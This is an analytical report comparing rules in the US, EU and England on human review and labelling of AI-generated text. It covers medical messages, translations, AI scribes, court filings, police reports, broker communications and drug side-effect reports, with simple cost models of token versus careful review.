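The two rules also require different qualifications for reviewers. California requires a license, which anyone can verify, but it doesn't have to be in a relevant field. A dentist reviewing a message about heart failure seems to meet the requirement. The EU requires knowledge of the subject, which makes more sense but is easier to dispute.

An earlier version of California's bill probably required a label on reviewed messages, telling patients that AI generated the text and a human reviewed it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) still describes this label, but it also lists an exemption for reviewed messages among the bill's recent amendments. The final law contains only the exemption, so providers don't have to tell patients that AI wrote a reviewed message.

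A hospital that sends an unreviewed message without the disclaimer may face a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and could lose permits, according to *California AB 3030*, Wrigley's summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. Doctors who do so answer to the state medical board. As under the EU rule, a provider can send every message unreviewed if each one carries the disclaimer.

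### Medical translations in the United States

The federal rule on machine translation offers no such alternative. It implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health care providers and insurers that receive federal money, among others. The wording was still in place on July 20, 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

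A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language." A Spanish version of the heart patient's discharge summary would meet at least the last two conditions, while a notice about visiting hours might meet none. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, expects many health care documents to meet at least one.

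McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary of a 2024 letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that a bilingual employee's own claim to be proficient isn't sufficient. A hospital therefore can't simply ask any nurse who speaks some Spanish to review the page.

The department required human review because it concluded that error rates in all the studies it had reviewed were too high for use in health care, as quoted in Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies tested software that is now well out of date. But the rule sets no error rate below which a hospital could skip the review, so better software doesn't change the duty.

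Nguyen reports that the department also declined a request to have a translator check every machine translation, and chose not to require providers to notify patients about machine translation. A patient can therefore receive an unreviewed translation of a less important text without knowing it.

The department's letter allows a narrow exception for emergencies, when a translator may not be able to check a text until the emergency has passed. In that case, the provider should warn the patient that the translation may contain errors, and a translator has to review it as soon as practicable. This late review helps only if the hospital can still reach the patient or family to correct an error, such as instructions that doubled a dose.

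A disclaimer doesn't excuse a provider that ignores the rule. When the government judges whether a provider has given patients meaningful access, it gives substantial weight to the importance of the particular communication. It also considers whether the provider had effective written procedures for language access and followed them.

The translator's review doesn't cover errors in the English draft, so the hospital also needs a clinician to check that draft against the chart, which this rule doesn't mention. In California, a doctor might review an English message that software then translates into a language the doctor doesn't know. Unless the translator who reviews it is also a licensed provider, no licensed provider will have read the version the patient receives. AB 3030 doesn't address this case, so the cautious choice would be to include the disclaimer.

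California may soon go further than the federal rule. Another bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the legal definitions of "translation" and "qualified translator", according to Nguyen. It was pending in the state senate in May 2026.

### Recorded consultations in England

The NHS is encouraging the use of AI scribes that record consultations and write the notes. The third version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and family practices to make sure users review and approve everything the software produces before anyone acts on it. Hospitals and practices must also train staff and audit the notes regularly.

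Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, individual clinicians are "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of whatever enters the record. They must check the notes every time they use the scribe, soon enough for "a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the notes go into the record. The guidance doesn't set a limit in hours, but it would clearly rule out a delay like the one in Zhou and colleagues' study, where a doctor signed a dictated note after 146 days, when nobody could have remembered the conversation.

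If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check it too. This is sensible, but it is weaker than the US rule because the clinician decides whether the check is necessary and the guidance doesn't require a qualified translator.

NHS England also suggests ending each letter with a line stating that a scribe helped write it and that the professional responsible for the content has reviewed it. Letters are therefore both reviewed and labelled, much as under the arrangement that California dropped.

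One piece of advice allows a practice to delete the recording and transcript once the clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects patients' privacy, and the suggested wording for patients includes a promise to delete them. But deletion also makes review harder to evaluate, because an auditor needs the recording or transcript to find out what the clinician missed. A practice that wants to carry out the audits the NHS asks for should therefore keep a random sample of recordings for a limited time and tell patients that it does so.

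The guidance is not a law and carries no fines of its own, but a clinician who signs without checking could face a complaint or a negligence claim, and incorrect records can breach data protection law. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "largely uncharted" and warns that the hospital may ultimately face the claim.

These reviews became more important in July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, decided that some scribes don't count as devices. The exempt examples in its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) include software that summarizes a consultation or drafts a discharge summary for a clinician to review and edit. The legal test is whether the maker intends the product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, so review alone doesn't decide whether a product is a device. But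 in each exempt example, a clinician checks the output. One example that does count as a device saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for errors and omissions will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals, instead of within a regulated system that includes the manufacturer. Suppliers previously had to register their scribes as low-risk devices to get onto the NHS's list. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates also complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. Experts also worry that some scribes discard sound they classify as unimportant before transcribing the rest.

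The critics are right that a clinician can't do the manufacturer's testing. A doctor can notice that one note is wrong, but not that the software gets a certain drug wrong in one note out of 500, or that the software does worse with patients who have a strong accent. NHS England partly anticipated this in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA that asks hospital boards to monitor the tools and consider the risk of automation bias. But the letter leaves users responsible for approving the text and doesn't say how many errors a board should expect them to catch.

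### The dispute over exemptions

Critics worry that exemptions for reviewed text encourage token review. An organization that doesn't want the words "generated by AI" on its letters can avoid the label by having someone glance at each letter. A quick glance saves money, and the exemption applies whether the review takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

Let c be the cost of a careful review, t the cost of a token one, F the fine for claiming the exemption without a proper review, and g the chance that an authority discovers and proves it. Careful review is the cheaper choice if

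g > (c − t) / F

If a careful review costs $6, as before, and a 12-second token review costs $0.50, a $25,000 fine would make careful review cheaper even if the authority could prove only one in 4,500 token reviews. The fine is therefore large enough, but the authority may be unable to impose it. In California, a doctor who has read the message may not have broken the law, in which case F is zero. In the EU, a token review does break the rule, but g could be tiny because the publisher doesn't have to keep a record of individual reviews. An organization may still prefer careful review for reasons unrelated to the exemption, such as fear of lawsuits or concern for its patients.

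Labels don't correct errors. If 4% of messages contain an error, 4% still contain one after software adds a disclaimer. FPF, the think tank that produced the California summary, counts the provision for human involvement among the law's benefits. The European Commission's landing page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* describes disclosure as a way to help people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust", which is a more modest aim than making the text correct. For medical devices, the MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to try safer designs first. This fits the experiments in which people who knew that AI had written a misleading summary remembered the facts no better.

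Even a poor review can prevent more errors than a label. Suppose p is the share of texts with an error, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and h is the share that a label prompts recipients to find. The label leaves p(1 − h) of texts with an uncorrected error and the review leaves p(1 − d), so the review prevents more errors whenever d is greater than h. For a discharge summary, h is probably close to zero, because the patient's daughter doesn't have the chart. A reviewer who catches only 15% of the errors would help her more than a disclaimer. For the council story, h might be higher, since some readers attended the meeting and others can read the minutes. But a reader who finds the error protects only themselves unless the newspaper corrects it.

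This comparison leaves out the useful directions in California's rule for reaching a human. A patient who can easily ask "is ibuprofen safe with my heart pills?" can catch an error in a way that a label alone doesn't allow. The exemption drops both the directions and the disclaimer from reviewed messages, which can still contain errors, as signed summaries in the pediatric trial did.

If every text had to carry a label, reviewed or not, organizations could no longer use token review to avoid it, but they would also lose that incentive to review carefully. They could save money by dropping the reviewer, unless another rule required one. For high-risk messages, the best arrangement is probably the NHS's suggestion of mandatory review and a line disclosing the use of AI. The line costs almost nothing, although the word "reviewed" may reassure patients more than it should.

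Such a line also helps after a mistake is discovered. If a hospital learns in March that its software has been misreading an abbreviation since January, it has to find the affected letters, most of which a doctor will have reviewed. A disclosure line makes them searchable, as it did for the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County. A hospital that uses the exemption to omit the disclaimer should at least keep a hidden marker in its own records, or it may have to search every letter it sent.

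## Rules on review of legal, financial and medicines documents

US and English lawyers, Californian police officers, US brokers and drug companies must review a text and can't just label it, as publishers can under EU law. They are answerable for the finished text, whoever or whatever wrote it. The rules differ in how much each group must check, what records it must keep and what happens if it doesn't check.

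### Lawyers' duty to check

In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association explains how its model rules of professional conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and states enforce their own versions of the rules. A lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Brainstorming may need little, but before filing anything in court a lawyer must review the citations and analysis and correct any errors, including any omission of precedent that binds the court.

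In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer wants an AI tool to summarize a large set of long contracts. The lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

The example doesn't specify a sample size. A lawyer who checks 30 of 600 summaries and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% are faulty, so more than 50 of the other 570 could still be wrong. That may be good enough for a first look at a company's leases, but not if one missed clause could stop the deal. The test is also only useful if the remaining contracts resemble the sample and the vendor hasn't changed the model since.

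The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of actual or suspected AI use. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work.

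In one of the two cases, a barrister signed written arguments for a homeless man. The arguments cited a housing case that doesn't exist, under the reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. They also said the law "requires" a council to house someone who asks for a review of its decision, when the council only "may" do so. Anyone who looked up the reference number would have discovered that the housing case was invented. A reviewer had to read the section of the statute to notice the second error, which favored the client, so someone following a rule that covers only whether cases exist would have missed it.

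The judges also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their lawyers comply. At future hearings of this kind, the court may ask whether they have done so. The law centre that had instructed the barrister said it did not usually check counsel's citations. Mountford Chambers, a set of barristers, quotes the court's answer that professional standards matter even more when an overstretched charity depends on the lawyers it instructs.

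A lawyer who submits false material to a court can be publicly criticised, ordered to pay the other side's wasted costs, referred to a regulator or, for contempt of court, imprisoned for up to two years. The court expects criticism alone to be enough only in exceptional circumstances. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true, so a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot risks a costs order and referral to a regulator but not prison.

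### Courts that require a certificate

In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court based in Denver, adopted a rule specifically for AI. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, judges can respond to violations by treating the affected argument as abandoned, striking the document, deciding the appeal against the filer or imposing costs.

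According to Khusainov, the version proposed in September also required a human to verify the legal analysis. Henderson mentions only authorities and quotations in his account of the adopted rule. If the requirement to verify the analysis was dropped, the certificate covers the errors that are easiest to check but not the citation of real cases that don't support the argument.

Other American courts have made a variety of rules:

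| Court | What filers must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| One federal judge in Colorado | Attach a certificate to every filing, whether or not they used AI | December 2025 |
| Bankruptcy court, Southern District of California | Follow an order on AI in filings, which comes with a disclosure and certification form | January 2026 |
| Federal court in Kansas | Disclose and certify if the court orders it | January 2026 |
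| New York state courts | Review filings carefully and make sure they contain nothing invented, with no disclosure | June 2026 |
| Florida state courts | Vouch for every authority by signing, with no mention of AI | June 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | Certify human verification of authorities and quotations | January 2027 |

The broadest order is the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), which requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign the certificate. If they used AI, each must certify that the filer "or another human" personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, even if someone later edited it. The reviewer doesn't need to be a lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a litigant challenged what appears to be this order, partly as "legislating from the bench", and lost.

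*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, applies to all pleadings, motions and papers. *Standing Order 26-01* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, allows judges to require a party to name the AI tool, identify the passages it generated and certify that the filer personally verified each authority. Possible sanctions include disqualifying the lawyer and dismissing the case.

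Connecticut's state judges go further by also requiring filers to independently verify any evidence that AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Pennsylvania may adopt verification rules too. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) describes a committee that advises the state's supreme court and wants to keep fabricated information out of filings.

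These rules apply to the people who file documents, not to judges, so they would not have caught the faulty orders that two federal judges withdrew in 2025.

### Whether certificates add anything

Lawyers had to check their filings before any court required a certificate. Paykin (2026) makes this argument in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* against a New York bill that would require a separate sworn statement with every AI-assisted filing. Under existing rules, a lawyer's signature on a court paper certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, and courts have fined and suspended lawyers for citing invented cases without needing a rule on AI. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer $1,000 and notified the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

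Paykin's second objection is that nobody can say where AI use begins. The bill's definition would cover grammar suggestions, translation software and the program that makes a scanned exhibit searchable. If nearly every filing needs the same statement, judges can no longer treat it as a warning. A lawyer who lies in the statement also risks prosecution for perjury, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving it out.

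In *Is disclosure and certification of the use of generative AI really necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) called the impulse behind the first orders commendable but warned that certificates had "real disadvantages". The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a proposed certificate in 2024 after lawyers objected. Paykin reports that most of the early orders by individual judges have since lapsed or become narrower.

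Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings, but that the court keeps receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody has checked properly. This is a fair reply to the claim that existing duties are enough. It doesn't show that requiring a certificate would work better, because lawyers who ignore the existing duty could ignore that requirement too.

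Requiring filers to certify that they have checked their citations can help only if it makes more of them check. Suppose that 2% of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, that looking up every citation finds them all, and that 10% of filers don't do this. Of 10,000 briefs, 20 then reach the court with an invented case. If the certificate prompts half of those filers to check, the number falls to 10. At one minute per certificate, filers spend about 167 hours in total, or 17 hours for each invented case avoided. A judge and an opponent could lose that much time to one invented case, though many would take less. If the filers who skip the check sign anyway, the certificates prevent no invented cases.

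Nobody seems to have compared courts with and without certificates to test whether the certificates work. Paykin cites researcher Damien Charlotin's database, which lists more than 1,394 cases worldwide of AI-fabricated material in filings. Henderson reports that Charlotin has found fewer such cases this year and attributes this to greater awareness and better models. A court that introduced a certificate this year may therefore see fewer fake citations even if the certificate has no effect.

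Florida has the best solution so far. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The rule applies whether or not the filer used AI, so filers don't have to work out what counts as AI or complete an extra form. The court also barred lower courts from adding their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had come to vary from court to court.

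The signer vouches for the grounds of the filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but vouches for the authorities without that qualification. A lawyer who cites a fake case therefore breaks the promise even if they honestly believed the case was real, although the court can choose whether to impose a sanction. One weakness is that "accurately cited" may not cover a real case that fails to support the statement it is cited for.

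England may adopt a similar approach for some documents. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, proposes no new rule for documents that set out a party's claim or defense, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. The council worries that declarations of AI use would raise more questions and cause delays as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software. It would require a declaration when AI has generated evidence. According to Local Government Lawyer, the council's working group was still settling its position on witness statements in July 2026, and a final report was due later that year.

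Treating evidence more strictly than argument makes sense, because an opponent can look up a case but not what a witness said in a solicitor's office. However, the council's proposal also exempts transcription as merely administrative, even though speech software can mishear a witness. The witness could correct the mistake before signing, if they notice it.

New South Wales has stricter rules. According to the council's summary of the practice note, a witness statement must declare that AI did not generate its content. An author who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case.

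### Police reports in California

California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, requires police departments to have a policy that each AI-assisted report must name the AI program, state that AI wrote all or part of the report, and be signed by the officer who prepared it. The disclosure can appear on each page or within the text.

By signing, the officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger promise than the default statement in Axon's Draft One, which refers only to the officer's recollection. But the law doesn't require the officer to play the recording, so an officer who relies on memory alone can still sign in good faith.

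The department must keep the first draft, defined as the text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage the draft came from. An auditor can use these records to trace the report back to the footage if the department still has it, but this section of the law does not require the department to keep the footage.

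Only the final report counts as the officer's statement. Without this provision, a defense lawyer could present every correction as a change in the officer's story, and officers would have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. The defense may still find the draft useful, for example if it contains a witness's remark that the officer deleted.

The section sets no penalty for an officer who signs without checking or for a department that loses the drafts. An officer who knowingly signs a false report may face punishment under other laws, but a careless one probably won't unless the department disciplines them.

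### Brokers' messages to customers

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers. Its Rule 2210, as it stood in 2025, divides written messages by audience:

- A retail communication reaches more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days. In most cases, a qualified principal, meaning a supervisor registered with FINRA, must approve it before use.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer ordinary investors in that time. The firm must supervise it but can decide from the risks how much to review and when.
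- An institutional communication goes only to professional investors such as banks and pension funds. The firm can review it afterwards if it trains its staff, documents the training and monitors whether they follow its procedures.

Some retail communications are exempt from advance approval, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm can supervise these as it does correspondence.

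FINRA reminded firms in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its guidance on advertising adds that a chatbot's messages may belong to any of the three categories, depending on the type and number of recipients.

Suppose a broker's software condenses a property fund's 90-page report into a short email and leaves out that the fund can suspend withdrawals. If the email goes to 20 customers, the firm may not read it until after it is sent, if at all. If it goes to 30, a principal has to approve it first. The error is equally likely in both cases but can harm more people in the second. A threshold based on the number of recipients therefore selects texts for prior approval by possible harm, but only crudely, because one customer with their life savings in the fund could lose more than 30 others with small stakes.

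Rule 2210 covers this omission because it bars a firm from leaving out a material fact if that makes the message misleading. But the principal has to approve the email, not compare it with the report, and a principal reading half a page about rental income would have no reason to think of suspended withdrawals.

The categories fit chatbots less well. If a chatbot writes a different answer to each of 10,000 customers, each answer could count as correspondence, which the firm may review later and only in part, whereas a single standard answer sent to all of them would need approval in advance. Firms that personalize their messages could therefore review less before release, even though each new answer could contain a new mistake. A firm could reduce this risk by limiting the chatbot to approved answers, but the replies would be less helpful.

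FINRA's rule requires firms to keep a copy of each retail and institutional communication for three years, with the dates of use and the name of any principal who approved it. Firms must also record the source of any statistics in tables and charts, so an auditor can roughly trace the numbers. The rule doesn't specifically require them to keep any AI-generated first draft. FINRA can fine firms and individuals, suspend them or exclude them from the industry.

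### Side-effect reports

Drug companies receive reports of suspected side effects in letters, emails and phone calls. They have to record the patient, the drug, the reaction and its seriousness in a standard form and send it to regulators. Software can extract these details and produce a draft of the form.

A small extraction error can delay a warning about a medicine. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect and 90 days to report a non-serious one. A night in hospital makes a case serious, so if the software misses that detail in an email, the report could arrive 75 days late.

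Under Module VI of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices*, companies should check the quality of data entry either systematically or by regularly evaluating a random sample. They should be able to compare the stored data with the original report, so the report has to remain easy to find. This guidance predates large language models and concerns data entry in general, but it does not limit sampling to entries typed by people.

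The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life of a medicine makes the company responsible for validating its models, monitoring them and documenting how well they perform. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers, published a draft report on AI in drug-safety monitoring in May 2025. The CIOMS working group recommends matching human oversight to the risk, which can range from a person deciding on each output to people monitoring the system as a whole.

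US rules require companies to have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting side effects, but don't specify that a person must check each extracted detail. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that companies provide more evidence of an AI model's reliability when the model has more influence on a decision and a wrong decision would do more harm. The proposal covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, including drugs already on sale.

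Sampling is easier to defend for reports of suspected drug reactions than for discharge summaries, where each patient's care depends on their own summary. Regulators look for patterns across thousands of reports, and these can still be visible when a few entries are wrong. But a systematic error, such as software always misreading the same brand name, may hide a pattern, and a single report of a very rare reaction can matter a great deal. A company could reasonably have a person check every case classified as serious and a sample of the rest, as long as the sample is also checked for serious cases misclassified as non-serious.

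If software that sorts incoming emails misses a side effect reported in one, the company creates no entry for it, and a random check of entries can't find the mistake. The most harmful omission may be among these, so the company also needs to sample the emails that the software set aside.

### How the four compare

| | Who reviews | How much they check | What the organization keeps | Possible penalty |
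|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | The lawyer who uses or relies on the AI; in some courts, any human | Every authority in a court filing; other work according to tool and task | Usually only the signed filing, with a certificate in some courts | Costs, dismissal, professional discipline; prison for deliberate deception |
| California police | The officer who prepared the report | The whole report | AI's first draft, user's name and list of footage, for as long as the report | None stated in the section |
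| US brokers | A registered principal, for messages that need approval | Most retail communications before use; others according to risk | The message, the approver's name and dates, for three years | Fine, suspension or exclusion |
| Drug companies | Trained staff | All entries or a regular random sample, in the EU | Safety data, until ten years after the drug's authorization ends in the EU | Up to 5% of EU turnover for drugs authorized by the EU; loss of approval in the US |

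The rules for brokers set the clearest requirement for a reviewer's qualifications, but principals are trained in securities rules, not in finding what a summary omits. The police officer was present at the recorded event and knows things the recording doesn't show. Lawyers have the easiest sources to check because judgments and statutes are public.

None of these rules requires an organization to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. *Formal Opinion 512* comes close with its contract example, but there the lawyer tests the software, not the person who reviews its output. Courts mostly learn about failed reviews from opposing parties, who can expose only the errors they can see.

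FINRA's Rule 3120 requires brokerage firms to test their supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year. A firm could do this by planting omissions in old emails and counting how many its principals find. It could also check that each of 50 emails has an approval and a date, but this would only show that someone signed them, not whether that person would have noticed an omission.

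California's law requires departments to keep the unedited draft, which is the best material for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, but nobody has to compare it with the reviewed version. In the EU, drug companies that check a random sample of entries against the original letters and emails can estimate the residual error rate if staff have already reviewed those entries. To calculate the detection rate as well, a company would only have to store what the software extracted before anyone corrected it.
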